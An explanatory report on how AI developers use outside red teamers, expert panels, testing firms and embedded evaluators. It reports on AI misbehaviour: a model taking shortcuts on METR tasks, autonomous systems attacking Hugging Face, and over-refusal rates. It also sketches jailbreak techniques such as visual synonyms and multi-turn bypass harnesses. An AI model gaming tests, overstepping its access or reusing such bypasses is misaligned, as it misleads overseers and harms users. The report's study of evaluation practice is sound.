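# Outside labor in frontier AI evaluation: red-teaming networks, expert panels and testing vendors

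## What is outside evaluation labor, and why do developers buy it?

Frontier AI evaluation tests the most capable general-purpose AI models to find out what they can do, how they fail and whether the protections around them hold. Companies such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude) test a new model before release and often keep testing it afterwards. Their employees do much of this work, and outsiders do the rest. These outsiders include biologists who spend a few hours testing how much a model helps with laboratory work, contractors paid by the task to provoke a chatbot, security companies that build mock networks for a model to attack, and nonprofit researchers who work in the developer's office for some weeks.

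OpenAI has regularly used outside testers since the 2022 launch of its image generator DALL-E 2, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). These arrangements have since multiplied. In November 2026, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups would begin work with access to some of its internal systems.

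### What evaluators do

To measure a capability, an evaluator writes or selects a set of problems, connects the model to the tools they require, sets a budget of time and computing, and grades the results. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and retries is called its harness. Both the harness and the budget can change the score a good deal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which models attacked simulated computer networks. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. An evaluator who stops early may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

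A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, for example with biological or cyber attacks. This can take a lot of human work. In its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), addressed to the US standards agency, OpenAI described an early study of whether GPT-4 made information about biological threats easier to get. The company randomly assigned half of the participants, who were biology experts and students, to work with the internet and other ordinary sources, and gave the other half GPT-4 as well. Outside biosecurity specialists helped to design the tasks, trained participants in safety and graded the answers. GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage, too small to be conclusive. The model is now several generations old, but the study still shows how outsiders can add to a developer's knowledge of its own model, in this case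 by recognizing what a useful answer to a biological question would look like.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that should stop a model from giving harmful help. The usual way to test them is to attack them. Red teaming means testing a model by acting as an adversary or a difficult user to find failures, and external red teaming is the same work done by people the developer does not employ. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military, which had some of its own forces play the enemy in war games; computer security borrowed it from there. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, described AI red teaming as an organized search for a system's weak points, often done with its developer. OpenAI uses the term somewhat more broadly, to include harmless requests that happen to produce harmful answers.

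The attacks range from rewording requests to building software. Ahmad and colleagues report that red teamers got sexually explicit images past DALL-E's defenses with "visual synonyms", requests for permitted things that look like forbidden ones. By 2026 the UK institute's testers were using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a harness that applied one bypass pattern to GPT-5.5 across a series of malicious requests over multiple turns.

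Evaluators also have to choose which version of a model to test. A checkpoint is a version saved during training, and an early one may behave quite differently from the finished product. A helpful-only model is trained to answer every request, so that refusals do not hide what it knows. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a helpful-only model to a panel of biology specialists, who tried their own scenarios and scored how much the answers would help a novice. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company calls this expert probing and distinguishes it from red teaming, because the panel was judging capability rather than trying to break a safeguard.

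Much of the remaining labor goes into writing test items and checking grades. Test items can lack a necessary file, mark a correct answer wrong or leave the solution where the model can find it. Models also exploit such flaws. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured in the hours a person would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours, according to OpenAI. Human reviewers then found that the model had used shortcuts in some of its successes, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Reviewing transcripts can therefore affect the published figure as much as designing the test does. Developers usually report such results in a system card, a document published with a model that describes its tests and safeguards.

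### Five ways to buy the work

A red-teaming network is a standing pool of vetted experts whom the developer can call on. An expert panel is a group of paid specialists who try or grade a model on tasks from their field. Data-labor vendors supply contractors who write prompts, grade answers and label data. Testing firms sell model testing as a finished service, using their own methods and staff. An independent evaluator chooses its own methods and reaches its own conclusions. It may do this through an embedded assessment, in which its staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems.

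| Outside worker | Who pays | Who directs the work | Who owns or controls the results | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network member | Developer, per project | Developer picks the project and the people | Developer, under a non-disclosure agreement | Standing membership; sometimes 5–10 hours a year |
| Panel expert | Developer | Developer sets the survey; experts may invent the scenarios | Developer approves publication | Typically one model launch |
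| Vendor contractor | Vendor, from the developer's fee | Developer's instructions, through the vendor | Developer, in all likelihood | By the task or batch |
| Testing firm | Developer | Firm, within an agreed scope | Contract decides; developer reviews publication | One engagement, which may recur |
| Independent evaluator | Its own funders, the developer or both | Evaluator, within the access granted | Evaluator writes the report; developer may seek redactions | Weeks to months |

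These are typical terms, and individual contracts depart from them. Ownership is the hardest column to fill. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 let outside assessors use their work for noncommercial research, but only after the company has approved the publication in writing. Anything they discover by using an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. The ownership entry for vendor contractors is an inference from the nature of made-to-order work. Most of the supply chain is undisclosed. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records that OpenAI disclosed neither its main sources of new human-generated data nor the instructions it gives them, though that entry concerns data for building models rather than evaluating them.

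Payment varies most among independent evaluators. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is charging no fee for its six-week pilot inside OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, although OpenAI covers the computing. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) provides for six staff from Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, to spend four months at OpenAI.

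The table does not include volunteers. More than 2,000 of them attacked large language models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, as Gillespie and colleagues note, but developers would find it hard to arrange a public event like that on demand for an unreleased product.

### Hiring or buying

The most obvious reason developers buy outside labor is that evaluation requires expertise in many fields. OpenAI told NIST that any single organization would struggle to hire leading experts in every topic that bears on AI safety. In its 2023 call for a red-teaming network, OpenAI listed 26 fields, from chemistry and law to child safety and steganography (the hiding of messages), and said a member might contribute as few as 5 to 10 hours a year.

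If a developer needs a specialist for 10 hours a year, that work fills about 0.6% of a full-time post of 1,800 hours. One employee would need to cover 180 such specialties to fill the post. Even hiring one person from each of the 26 fields for 10 hours apiece would add up to only 260 hours, or around 14% of a single post. These figures leave out the cost of finding, vetting and briefing each expert, which hardly falls when the expert works fewer hours. That overhead is a reason to keep a standing pool of experts, or to pay a vendor to keep one.

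Demand for evaluation labor is also uneven. OpenAI said in 2024 that most of its expert red teaming took place before a major release. More than 50 experts helped to test GPT-4 before its launch in March 2023. If 50 people each gave 10 hours in the final two weeks, the developer would need the equivalent of about six full-time staff for that fortnight and would have no such work for them afterwards.

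This reason may be becoming weaker. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests on the final checkpoint come too late for some of the most serious risks, because a model can do damage inside the company long before its public release. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Practice has begun to shift too. Apollo's *Scheming research* page lists a comparison with pre-release checkpoints for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released in July 2026. If testing has to run throughout development, a developer needs evaluators all year, which favors employees or long-term embedded evaluators over experts called in when needed.

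Developers also want a view from outside. OpenAI describes third-party assessment as a protection against self-confirmation, the tendency of a team to find what it already believes. Gillespie and colleagues write that staff red teamers have job security but may be unable to refuse an assignment, and that company norms or non-disclosure agreements may keep them from raising concerns in public. Outsiders have other income and other colleagues, but they also sign non-disclosure agreements, so working from outside does not by itself free them to speak publicly.

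Secrecy is a strong reason to hire evaluators as employees instead of using outside labor. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and a working method for defeating its safeguards is itself dangerous knowledge. Ahmad and colleagues accept that internal teams may have to do the testing where intellectual property or legal concerns make outside testing impractical. Each additional test site also needs to be secured. OpenAI disclosed that in 2026 a misconfigured test environment at Irregular, a security firm that tests its models, let models reach the public internet during exercises that should have been sealed off. Using employees doesn't rule out such accidents. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the same year.

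Speed and accumulated knowledge also favor in-house testing. Employees see a model first and have the early test results, so they can start while an outsider is still waiting for a contract and a login. They also know which harness brings out the model's best performance, which a newcomer has to learn or ask about. Some experiments are too large to hand over. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, its staff trained the model toward harmful uses to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. The company judged that few outside groups had the infrastructure to repeat this, so it asked outside groups to review the methods over several weeks instead, and changed the procedure in response to their comments.

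Developers therefore tend to use both internal teams and outside experts. Ahmad and colleagues describe a pattern in which internal teams make the first decisions about what to test, and outside experts then narrow or widen the list based on their knowledge of their fields.

### Extra labor and outside check

Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for external red teaming: discovering new risks, stress-testing protections, adding specialist knowledge and providing independent assessment. An employee with the right training could serve most of these, but the public value of independent assessment depends on the assessor not working for the developer in the ordinary sense. An outsider can serve more than one purpose at once. For example, an outside chemist who finds a way around a filter gives the developer a fault to repair and also produces evidence about whether the model was ready for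 release.

Supplying labor to a developer and checking that developer conflict because they call for different terms. A developer buying labor will reasonably want to choose the questions, receive the answers in confidence and decide what to do about them. An assessor checking the developer must be able to pick an unwelcome question and publish the answer. OpenAI's embedded assessments of November 2026 include both arrangements. Goodfire, a company that analyzes the internal workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. METR will set its own priorities within one agreed training run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work, but welcomed it.

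Financial ties worsen the conflict. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists both independence and expertise as things an evaluator needs, and rules out holding equity in the company under evaluation. More than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) go further and want embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier developers, take no payment that depends on their findings, and have funding they can count on after an unflattering report. OpenAI says that it never ties payment to results. That removes the most direct incentive to produce favorable findings, but a firm that hopes for another contract can still feel pressure to please the developer.

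An evaluator that refuses the fee still depends on the developer for access. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff who enter and decides whether to grant their requests to see more. Developers can also limit what evaluators publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

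## How do standing red-teaming networks recruit and use experts?

### From one-off recruitment to a standing pool

OpenAI first recruited outside red teamers for one model at a time. In February 2022, it invited 23 external researchers to look for flaws in its image generator DALL-E 2 before release, according to a press article in the AI Incident Database.

A larger effort followed for GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022, about seven months before the launch. *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, puts the number of recruits at 41 researchers and industry professionals. OpenAI's figure of more than 50 experts may include people who joined later. The company first chose risk areas based on problems in earlier models and on fields where users were becoming more interested in language models. It then looked for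 people with research or work experience in those areas, mainly in 13 fields that included biological risk, law and education.

This method found knowledgeable people, but they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the US, Canada and the UK, as OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company also had to search for experts again for each major model.

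OpenAI announced its Red Teaming Network in September 2023 to address both problems. It described the network as a community of trusted experts that would replace one-off selection before major launches and could test models at several stages of development. The call for applicants listed 26 fields, twice as many as the Forum gives for GPT-4, and gave priority to applicants from a range of countries.

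### The network's terms

Applicants to OpenAI's red-teaming network did not need experience with AI. OpenAI wanted people with expertise in a relevant field (such as child protection), fluency in more than one language and enthusiasm for AI safety. It also wanted people from different regions and underrepresented groups. It listed technical ability as optional.

OpenAI also asked for "no conflicts of interest" without defining the phrase, and seems to have read it loosely. A strict reading would rule out many of the best candidates, because a leading chemist or security researcher often has a company, a grant or a research program that early access to a model could help. Ahmad and colleagues wrote a year later that red teamers often have research interests or other stakes, and that early access may give them an unfair advantage in research or business. The call also pointed applicants to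 another OpenAI program that gives researchers free credits for its products, so the company apparently didn't see such support as a conflict.

Joining OpenAI's network did not guarantee any work. The company chose members for each project by fit and told them not to expect to test every model. It also promised to emphasize new perspectives in later campaigns, which should have kept it from calling on the same few people every time. Each member agreed with OpenAI on how much time to commit, which could be as little as 5 hours a year.

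OpenAI paid members only for time spent on a project. Its call gave no hourly rate and offered no retainer. Project work came under a non-disclosure agreement, though membership did not stop anyone from publishing their own research. Between campaigns, members could discuss general red-teaming practices and findings with one another, which gave them a professional community that one-off recruits would have had to find for themselves.

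To match experts to each campaign, a network needs a much wider range of expertise than any single campaign uses. Ahmad and colleagues report that for GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misleading pictures and biased depictions of people mattered more. An expert who was central to one campaign might have had little to add to the other.

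### What became of the network

Applications closed on December 1, 2023, and OpenAI aimed to tell applicants the outcome by the end of the year. In a notice on the page at the time, OpenAI said it might open another round "in the near future". It later replaced this with a shorter notice that doesn't mention another round. In November 2026 the page still listed applications as closed and showed no sign of a second round.

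The first major test after the deadline began about three months later. Between early March and late June 2024, more than 100 external red teamers tested GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text. Together they spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The group was much wider than the one for GPT-4, although the totals don't show how many people covered each language.

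Many of the testers probably came from the network, although OpenAI doesn't name it in its account of this red teaming. The list of the testers' fields matches the 26 fields in the network call, in the same order. The work ran in four phases, with 10, 30, 65 and 65 people, for a total of 170 places. If "more than 100" testers means a little over 100, each person took part in up to 1.7 phases on average, so OpenAI was evidently calling some testers back as the model changed.

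The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) names the network and describes a blind comparison its members carried out. Members held open-ended conversations in an interface that showed unlabeled answers from GPT-4o and the newer o1 side by side. They chose which risks to explore based on their own expertise and marked which model was less safe, if either. OpenAI counted only conversations in which a member thought at least one answer was unsafe. In these, members rated o1 safer 59.75% of the time, GPT-4o safer 28.48% of the time, and the two tied 11.76% of the time.

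The card's account of the comparison does not give the number of members or conversations. If the three percentages are ordinary rounded shares of whole conversations, the smallest total that fits them is 323. A sample of that size would be reasonable for measuring a broad preference but small for any single field. The result also can't show how often o1 is safe in normal use, because OpenAI left out every conversation in which both models seemed safe.

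The reasons behind the ratings were probably more useful to OpenAI than the totals. Members sometimes marked o1 down because it gave more detail in response to dangerous requests. When they asked about ways to attach a rope for rock climbing, o1 gave a more in-depth answer than GPT-4o, and a climber might have relied on it too much. Some members preferred GPT-4o's refusals because they explained more and pointed to help. On some health questions, o1 avoided drawing conclusions about a person's traits even when these were relevant to a good answer. The experts' idea of safety conflicted here with the policy OpenAI had trained into the model, and a test that only checked compliance with that policy would have passed these answers.

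OpenAI still described the network as part of its testing in December 2024, when it invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (April 2025), submitted to a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers, says that the company's red teaming efforts "leverage" the network. The report gives the GPT-4o campaign as an example of how OpenAI uses red teaming.

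Neither that report nor the original call gives the number of members. The GPT-4o and o1 system cards name people who tested those models, but these lists are only a partial substitute because they omit members who were never asked to test. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many people applied, what share OpenAI accepted or how many accepted members did any paid work. It is also unclear whether the network still operates on its 2023 terms.

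Other routes into outside testing have opened since. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would make GPT-5.5 answer all five of its biological safety questions. OpenAI invited "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and also took new applications, and it could admit unsuccessful applicants to later cohorts without asking them to reapply. The program works much like a standing pool, except that it pays for success rather than for time, as the 2023 network does. An expert who spends a week failing to break the model may therefore receive nothing, even though the attempt gives OpenAI some evidence about its safeguards. It is not clear whether the vetted list drew on the 2023 network.

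OpenAI planned to hire red-teaming organizations to test for cybersecurity risks and to set up a system of trusted partners, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Fellowship* (OpenAI, 2026) invites applications from outside researchers and engineers and lists safety evaluation among the fellowship's priorities. But the fellowship funds research for a fixed period of almost five months, so it doesn't give the company specialists to call on at short notice.

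### Microsoft's alliance and other developers

Microsoft could instead draw on a large internal pool of experts. The Frontier Model Forum reports that after Microsoft learned of GPT-4 in October 2022, more than 20 of its specialists in law, policy, security and other areas tested the raw model. More than 50 then tested the Bing chatbot in weekly rounds. Outside help seems to have been limited to a small group of national security specialists, who tried the model and gave interviews about what they found.

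By 2025 Microsoft's red team was asking how to adapt its methods to other languages and cultures. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) raised the idea of an open-source initiative that would draw on people from many backgrounds. Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) on July 27, 2026. Writing for the company's AI Red Team in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) argued that many of the most serious failures require specialist or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully reproduce.

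EXTRA has two parts, and only the specialist network resembles OpenAI's pool.

| | OpenAI Red Teaming Network | EXTRA university labs | EXTRA specialist network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Individual experts in 26 or more fields; number undisclosed | 18 labs | Researchers, practitioners and regional experts; no number given |
| Purpose | Test OpenAI's models and products | Pursue the labs' own safety and security research | Red team areas that Microsoft's staff may not fully cover |
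| Payment | For time spent on a project; no published rate | Unrestricted gifts; no amounts given | No terms given |
| Regional coverage | Worldwide call, with priority for geographic diversity | Six continents | Languages and cultures are a stated aim; no list of countries |

The universities that receive the gifts have more freedom than network members. Microsoft says it does not want to set deliverables or steer the research toward product requirements, so a university lab can study a problem that the company would rather avoid. The drawback for Microsoft is that the labs have no duty to test its next model. The money buys research capacity and goodwill, but no fixed amount of evaluation labor. Microsoft chose the recipients and can decide whether to give again.

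The geographic spread of the gifts is little evidence of how well anyone is testing AI in particular regions. The projects Microsoft describes are about attacks on AI systems and the use of AI by cyber defenders, and a lab in India or Brazil could work on either without testing a chatbot in a local language. The specialist network seems better suited to that testing, but Microsoft was still building it at the time of the announcement.

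The Forum's case studies of other developers describe only individual projects, so it is unclear whether those companies also keep pools of experts. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months in 2023. It taught them how to get around the model's refusals and built them a secure interface without the monitoring that applies to the public product. Google DeepMind used a language model to write test questions for another of its models, Gopher. The combined methods produced about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies. Such automation can take over repetitive attacks, but someone who knows the subject still has to judge the replies in a field like biosecurity. The Forum includes no case from Meta.

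### What a pool gains and what it loses

A standing pool of experts saves time when a developer has only a few weeks to test. Red teamers had access to o1-preview, an early version of o1, from early August to mid-September 2024, and work on o1 itself began in October. An open call could not have fitted into the first testing period or the weeks between it and the second. OpenAI's network took applications from September to December 2023, and most of the vetting and contracting still had to follow. With a pool, the developer can vet and contract experts in advance and then only has to ask who is free.

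How much vetting time a network saves depends on how often its members work. Suppose a company spends five staff hours checking and contracting each expert. A pool of 200 would take 1,000 hours to set up, while hiring 40 new people for a single campaign would take 200. The totals are equal after five such campaigns, when the average member has worked once, and the pool saves staff time only after that. A developer could get some of this benefit by keeping the contact details of the 40 people who did good work last time, but it would have a narrower range of experts to match to very different models.

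A standing pool also reduces how often a developer has to train new experts. Anthropic's biosecurity experts had to learn how to jailbreak a model before they could assess its knowledge. Returning experts already have this skill, and they can compare a new model with the last one they tested.

Experience can make testers predictable. If a developer fixes the faults a group found last year, the same group may find none this year, partly because its members reuse the methods they know. OpenAI's promise to bring in new perspectives addresses this risk, but recruiting new people takes up some of the time that a standing pool is supposed to save. The GPT-4o and o1 system cards do not separate new testers from returning ones in their accounts of red teaming, so readers can't tell whether newcomers found different problems.

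A network that recruits only once will gradually lose its value unless the company replaces members or adds people by other routes. Idle members change jobs, lose touch with the company or acquire conflicts of interest, so the developer has to check them again before giving them access. Ahmad and colleagues expect that people will need ever more knowledge to judge a model's answers as its reasoning improves. A specialist whom OpenAI accepted in 2023, when GPT-4 was its leading model, may also struggle to find a subtle error in a 2026 model's work.

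The tested company also decides who joins the pool and who gets each later invitation, which weakens the pool as an outside check. OpenAI could stop inviting a member who rated its models harshly, and without a public membership list, nobody outside the company would notice.

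## How does a campaign turn expert effort into reusable tests?

Developers organize most expert testing into campaigns, each limited to one model, product or risk. An expert's finding usually starts as a single conversation that went wrong. To check the next model for the same fault, the developer needs a set of prompts, a rule for what counts as an acceptable answer, and a grader that can apply the rule without calling the expert back.

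Ahmad and colleagues divide a campaign into four steps. The developer chooses what to test and who will test it, decides which version of the model the testers will use, gives them an interface and instructions, and then sorts the results and builds evaluations from them. Outsiders supply many of the ideas, but OpenAI's staff make most of the decisions.

| Stage | What staff decide | What outside testers decide |
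|---|---|---|
| Threat modeling | The first list of risks and test areas | How to sharpen or widen an area, once they know the model |
| Choice of testers | Which fields, languages and backgrounds to include | Whether to take part |
| Model version | Which checkpoint, with which safeguards | No stated role |
| Interface and instructions | The tool, the briefing and how open the task is | What to try, above all in open-ended work |
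| Documentation | The format and the risk scale | What to report, how serious it is and why |
| Synthesis | Whether a finding breaks policy and whether it becomes a test | No stated role |

### Setting the scope

Threat modeling means working out what harms a model could do or help with, and which to test for first. Staff start from early test results, areas where previous models broke content policy and how people will probably use the new one. Ahmad and colleagues recommend giving each area a starting hypothesis about what could go wrong, who would suffer and who or what would cause it. Their appendix covers 16 areas, including privacy, law, persuasion and AI research. In medicine, for example, they ask whether the model has become more overconfident and whether it invents more citations.

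Giving experts a hypothesis to test saves them time. A physician who knows that the company is worried about invented citations can check for them from the start. But a hypothesis can also narrow the search to problems that staff already suspect, which is one reason to leave some of the testing open-ended.

Staff also decide which areas need human testers. Ahmad and colleagues would base this on how mature the existing tests are, and they find outside testers most useful when a model gains a new ability and nobody yet knows what a good benchmark would measure. Demand for experts in a field may therefore fall once a developer has a reliable test for it. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that outside testers of the o1 models covered the natural sciences, AI research, requests for help with real-world attacks, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around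 a model's refusals.

### Early or late versions of the model

An early checkpoint without safeguards lets testers look for new risks while the developer can still change how it trains the model. But the checkpoint is an unreliable guide to the model's full abilities. Ahmad and colleagues note that models at this stage are harder to use and less helpful than finished ones, so testers may miss abilities that later training brings out. Engineers may also have to prepare this non-standard version specially. Some early findings may no longer apply to the final model, after further training and added safeguards.

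A version with some safeguards lets testers check whether the model refuses what it should. A version with all its planned protections is closer to the product, though it may still lack the monitoring and account bans that apply after launch. Only the released product has all of these protections, but by then the public can already trigger any fault that testers find.

OpenAI's GPT-4o testing campaign had four phases, according to the system card. In the first, testers held single-exchange conversations with an early checkpoint, using speech and text. In the second, they used a version that had early safeguards and also accepted images. In the third, they had longer conversations with later checkpoints and release candidates, and in the fourth, they tested final candidates in real time in the iPhone app. Only 10 people tested the early checkpoint, which was the version most likely to change,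 while 65 tested the final candidates.

Microsoft's testing of GPT-4 followed a similar order. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2023), Microsoft first tested the raw model to find as many types of failure as possible and begin early fixes, then tested the Bing chatbot with protections in place over later rounds.

Late testing leaves little time for repairs, which may be enough to fix the specific problems testers report but not the underlying weakness. Four private red-teaming organizations received access to GPT-5.6 on June 3, 2026, 36 days before the date on OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The company changed its policies and safeguards as their reports came in, and it says it dealt with all of their findings before launch. In every round of its own testing, the UK's AI Security Institute found cyber jailbreaks that worked across many forbidden requests, and it often found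 them within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the ones it received, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

### Briefing testers and recording what they find

Before testing begins, staff write instructions that may describe the model, its known limits and safeguards, the priority risks and how to record results. Testers in exploratory campaigns can try what they like, while those in more structured campaigns are each assigned an area and a threat to imagine. Some testers have experience from earlier campaigns. ControlPlane, a security company, reports that one of its staff tested GPT-4o and three other OpenAI releases.

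The interface affects what testers find. An API (a connection for software) lets them run many prompts automatically, while the ordinary product shows them what a user would see. A specialized feedback tool can show several answers side by side, with set questions about each, which gives staff tidier data but leaves testers less room to explore. For DALL-E 3, testers used both the API and ChatGPT, which sometimes had different safeguards, so the same request could produce different results. Staff therefore need to know which interface each finding came from before they can judge how serious it is.

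OpenAI usually asks testers to submit either the prompt and answer or the whole conversation, along with a category, a risk rating and a note explaining the rating. The note may be more useful than the rating to someone who later writes a grading rule. Ahmad and colleagues expected documentation to get harder as models began holding longer conversations and using tools. By 2026 OpenAI was asking its outside red-teaming organizations for the full sequence of steps in an attack, so that staff could reproduce it.

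### Sorting findings against policy

After a campaign, staff check whether existing policy covers each example and, if so, whether the example violates it. If no policy applies, they have to write one or decide how they want the model to behave. If red teamers and the company disagree about what behavior is safe or acceptable, the company decides, and the automated grader then applies its decision to every later model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming should be accompanied by thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for the risks it uncovers.

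OpenAI doesn't disclose how many staff hours this work takes, but a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. GPT-4o's four phases had 170 places. If each place involved 10 hours of work and produced 20 examples, the campaign would have produced 3,400 examples from 1,700 hours of outside work. At five minutes per example, sorting them once would take about 283 staff hours, or seven weeks for one employee. That is about one staff hour for every six hours of outside work, not counting the time needed to plan the campaign, support the testers, fix the model or build a test.

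### From tester prompts to an automated check

DALL-E 3 is a clear example of how expert testing can become a reusable test. Open-ended testing exposed gaps in how the system handled misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI chose some narrower topics within these areas and had GPT-4 generate many more prompts from the ones the testers had written. In ChatGPT, a language model writes the request that DALL-E 3 receives, so a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model had refused each bad prompt or rewritten it enough to satisfy the policy before passing it on. Staff could repeat this check whenever they changed the system, without rehiring the testers.

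OpenAI also graded finished images, because a harmless-looking request can produce a harmful picture that a check on the request's wording would miss. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes one test in which GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts asking for pictures of public figures. An early version of the system produced such figures in 2.5% of its images, and the launch version produced none. Software detected the faces and GPT-4 suggested whose they were, but people still reviewed the labels.

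OpenAI's 2023 system card for DALL-E 3 lists early users' data and GPT-4's synthetic prompts as the main sources of the test prompts, and doesn't mention red teamers as a source. A year later, Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that red teamers' prompts were the seeds for the tests. Both accounts can be true if GPT-4 worked from the red teamers' prompts. But someone who read only the card would not know that outside experts had contributed to these tests, which makes it harder to estimate how much evaluation depends on outside labor.

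The same card gives a reason not to rely on expert prompts alone. OpenAI trained a classifier to spot sexual images and scored it by how reliably it ranked an offending image above a harmless one, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The first version scored 98.4 on a set labeled as red-team data but only 63.7 on data from early users. If OpenAI had looked only at the red-team set, this version would have seemed almost finished. Later changes raised the scores to 98.8 on the red-team set and 85.1 on the early-user data. One possible explanation for the gap is that people trying to break the system produce more blatant images than ordinary users do, though OpenAI doesn't explain how it assembled the red-team set.

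### A fault that the existing tests could not detect

During testing, GPT-4o on rare occasions answered in an imitation of the user's voice, which staff had not set out to provoke. Most of OpenAI's speech tests would have missed this, because the company made them by converting written prompts into audio and graded only the words of the reply.

OpenAI trained the model to keep to a few preset voices and built a classifier that compares the output with the chosen voice while the model is speaking. If the voices don't match, the system stops the reply. OpenAI tested the classifier on recordings of other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human samples. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in these clips, but it could still miss kinds of deviation that nobody had recorded. About 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages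 were false, so it sometimes cut off conversations needlessly.

The campaign also produced useful data that had little to do with attacks. Ahmad and colleagues say the testers' range of voices and accents helped OpenAI build tests of how well the model served different speakers and whether it refused consistently. In text-based testing, red teamers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, which led OpenAI to study whether one model could encode a message for another to read.

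Developers can also use a campaign's prompts to test whether safeguards are too strict. OpenAI reran the safeguards for GPT-4o's built-in image generator on data from external red teaming (*Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card*, 2025). With only the filters on prompts and images, the system produced unsafe output in 4.5% of cases and refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. Adding the chat model's refusals reduced the unsafe share to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals to 14.4%. OpenAI could see this trade-off only because it had also labeled which requests its policy allowed.

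### How tests age

Once staff have fixed a jailbreak, they can keep the prompt as an automated test and run it on each new model to check whether the weakness has returned. OpenAI has kept a set of jailbreaks from human red teaming in its safety evaluations hub, alongside an academic benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that staff retried previously known jailbreaks on that model, released in September 2026, and found no material regressions.

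A test stops being informative when every new model passes it. OpenAI introduced harder benchmarks based on real user conversations because its older safety tests had become too easy. With Astra, it also retired two tests of prompt injection, in which outside material such as a web page contains instructions meant to hijack the model. Each retirement creates new work for staff, outside experts or software.

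Software now does a growing share of that work, and outside testers' prompts are one source of test material among several. Automated attackers, including OpenAI's GPT-Red, wrote the fixed set of jailbreak prompts in the Astra card, and OpenAI designed its own prompts to test ChatGPT Images 2.5. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI still used human red teaming, combined with synthetic and user data, to measure refusals in biology.

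Any collection of successful attacks, including those in newer tests, is biased against the models the attackers targeted. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the prompts in Astra's high-risk biology set, while Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI had told the attackers to defeat earlier models, so we should expect those models to score low, and the gap exaggerates how much safer Astra is in general. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to create training data, which helps show that Astra had not merely learned to resist one attacker's habits, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

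OpenAI also uses automated tests to judge what outside red teamers submit. Its staff first check whether a jailbreak produces forbidden help on several examples. They then run it on a hacking benchmark to see whether the jailbroken model still performs well. For Astra, they ran a small part of the benchmark first and the full version later. This is an efficient way to find the most dangerous cyber jailbreaks, but it would be a poor way to assess a single bad medical answer or a subtle cultural mistake, which still need someone who can explain what is wrong.

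### What the process costs

Ahmad and colleagues say this form of red teaming takes a lot of time and money, and doubt that organizations with fewer resources could do it at scale. Converting findings into tests spreads the cost over later models, but the developer still has to pay for the first campaign. The method also exposes testers to disturbing material.

Another drawback is that early access may give testers an advantage in business or research. Ahmad and colleagues say this unfairness needs addressing but suggest no remedy. A developer could bar testers from using what they learn until release, although it would be hard to stop a researcher from using it to choose a better project.

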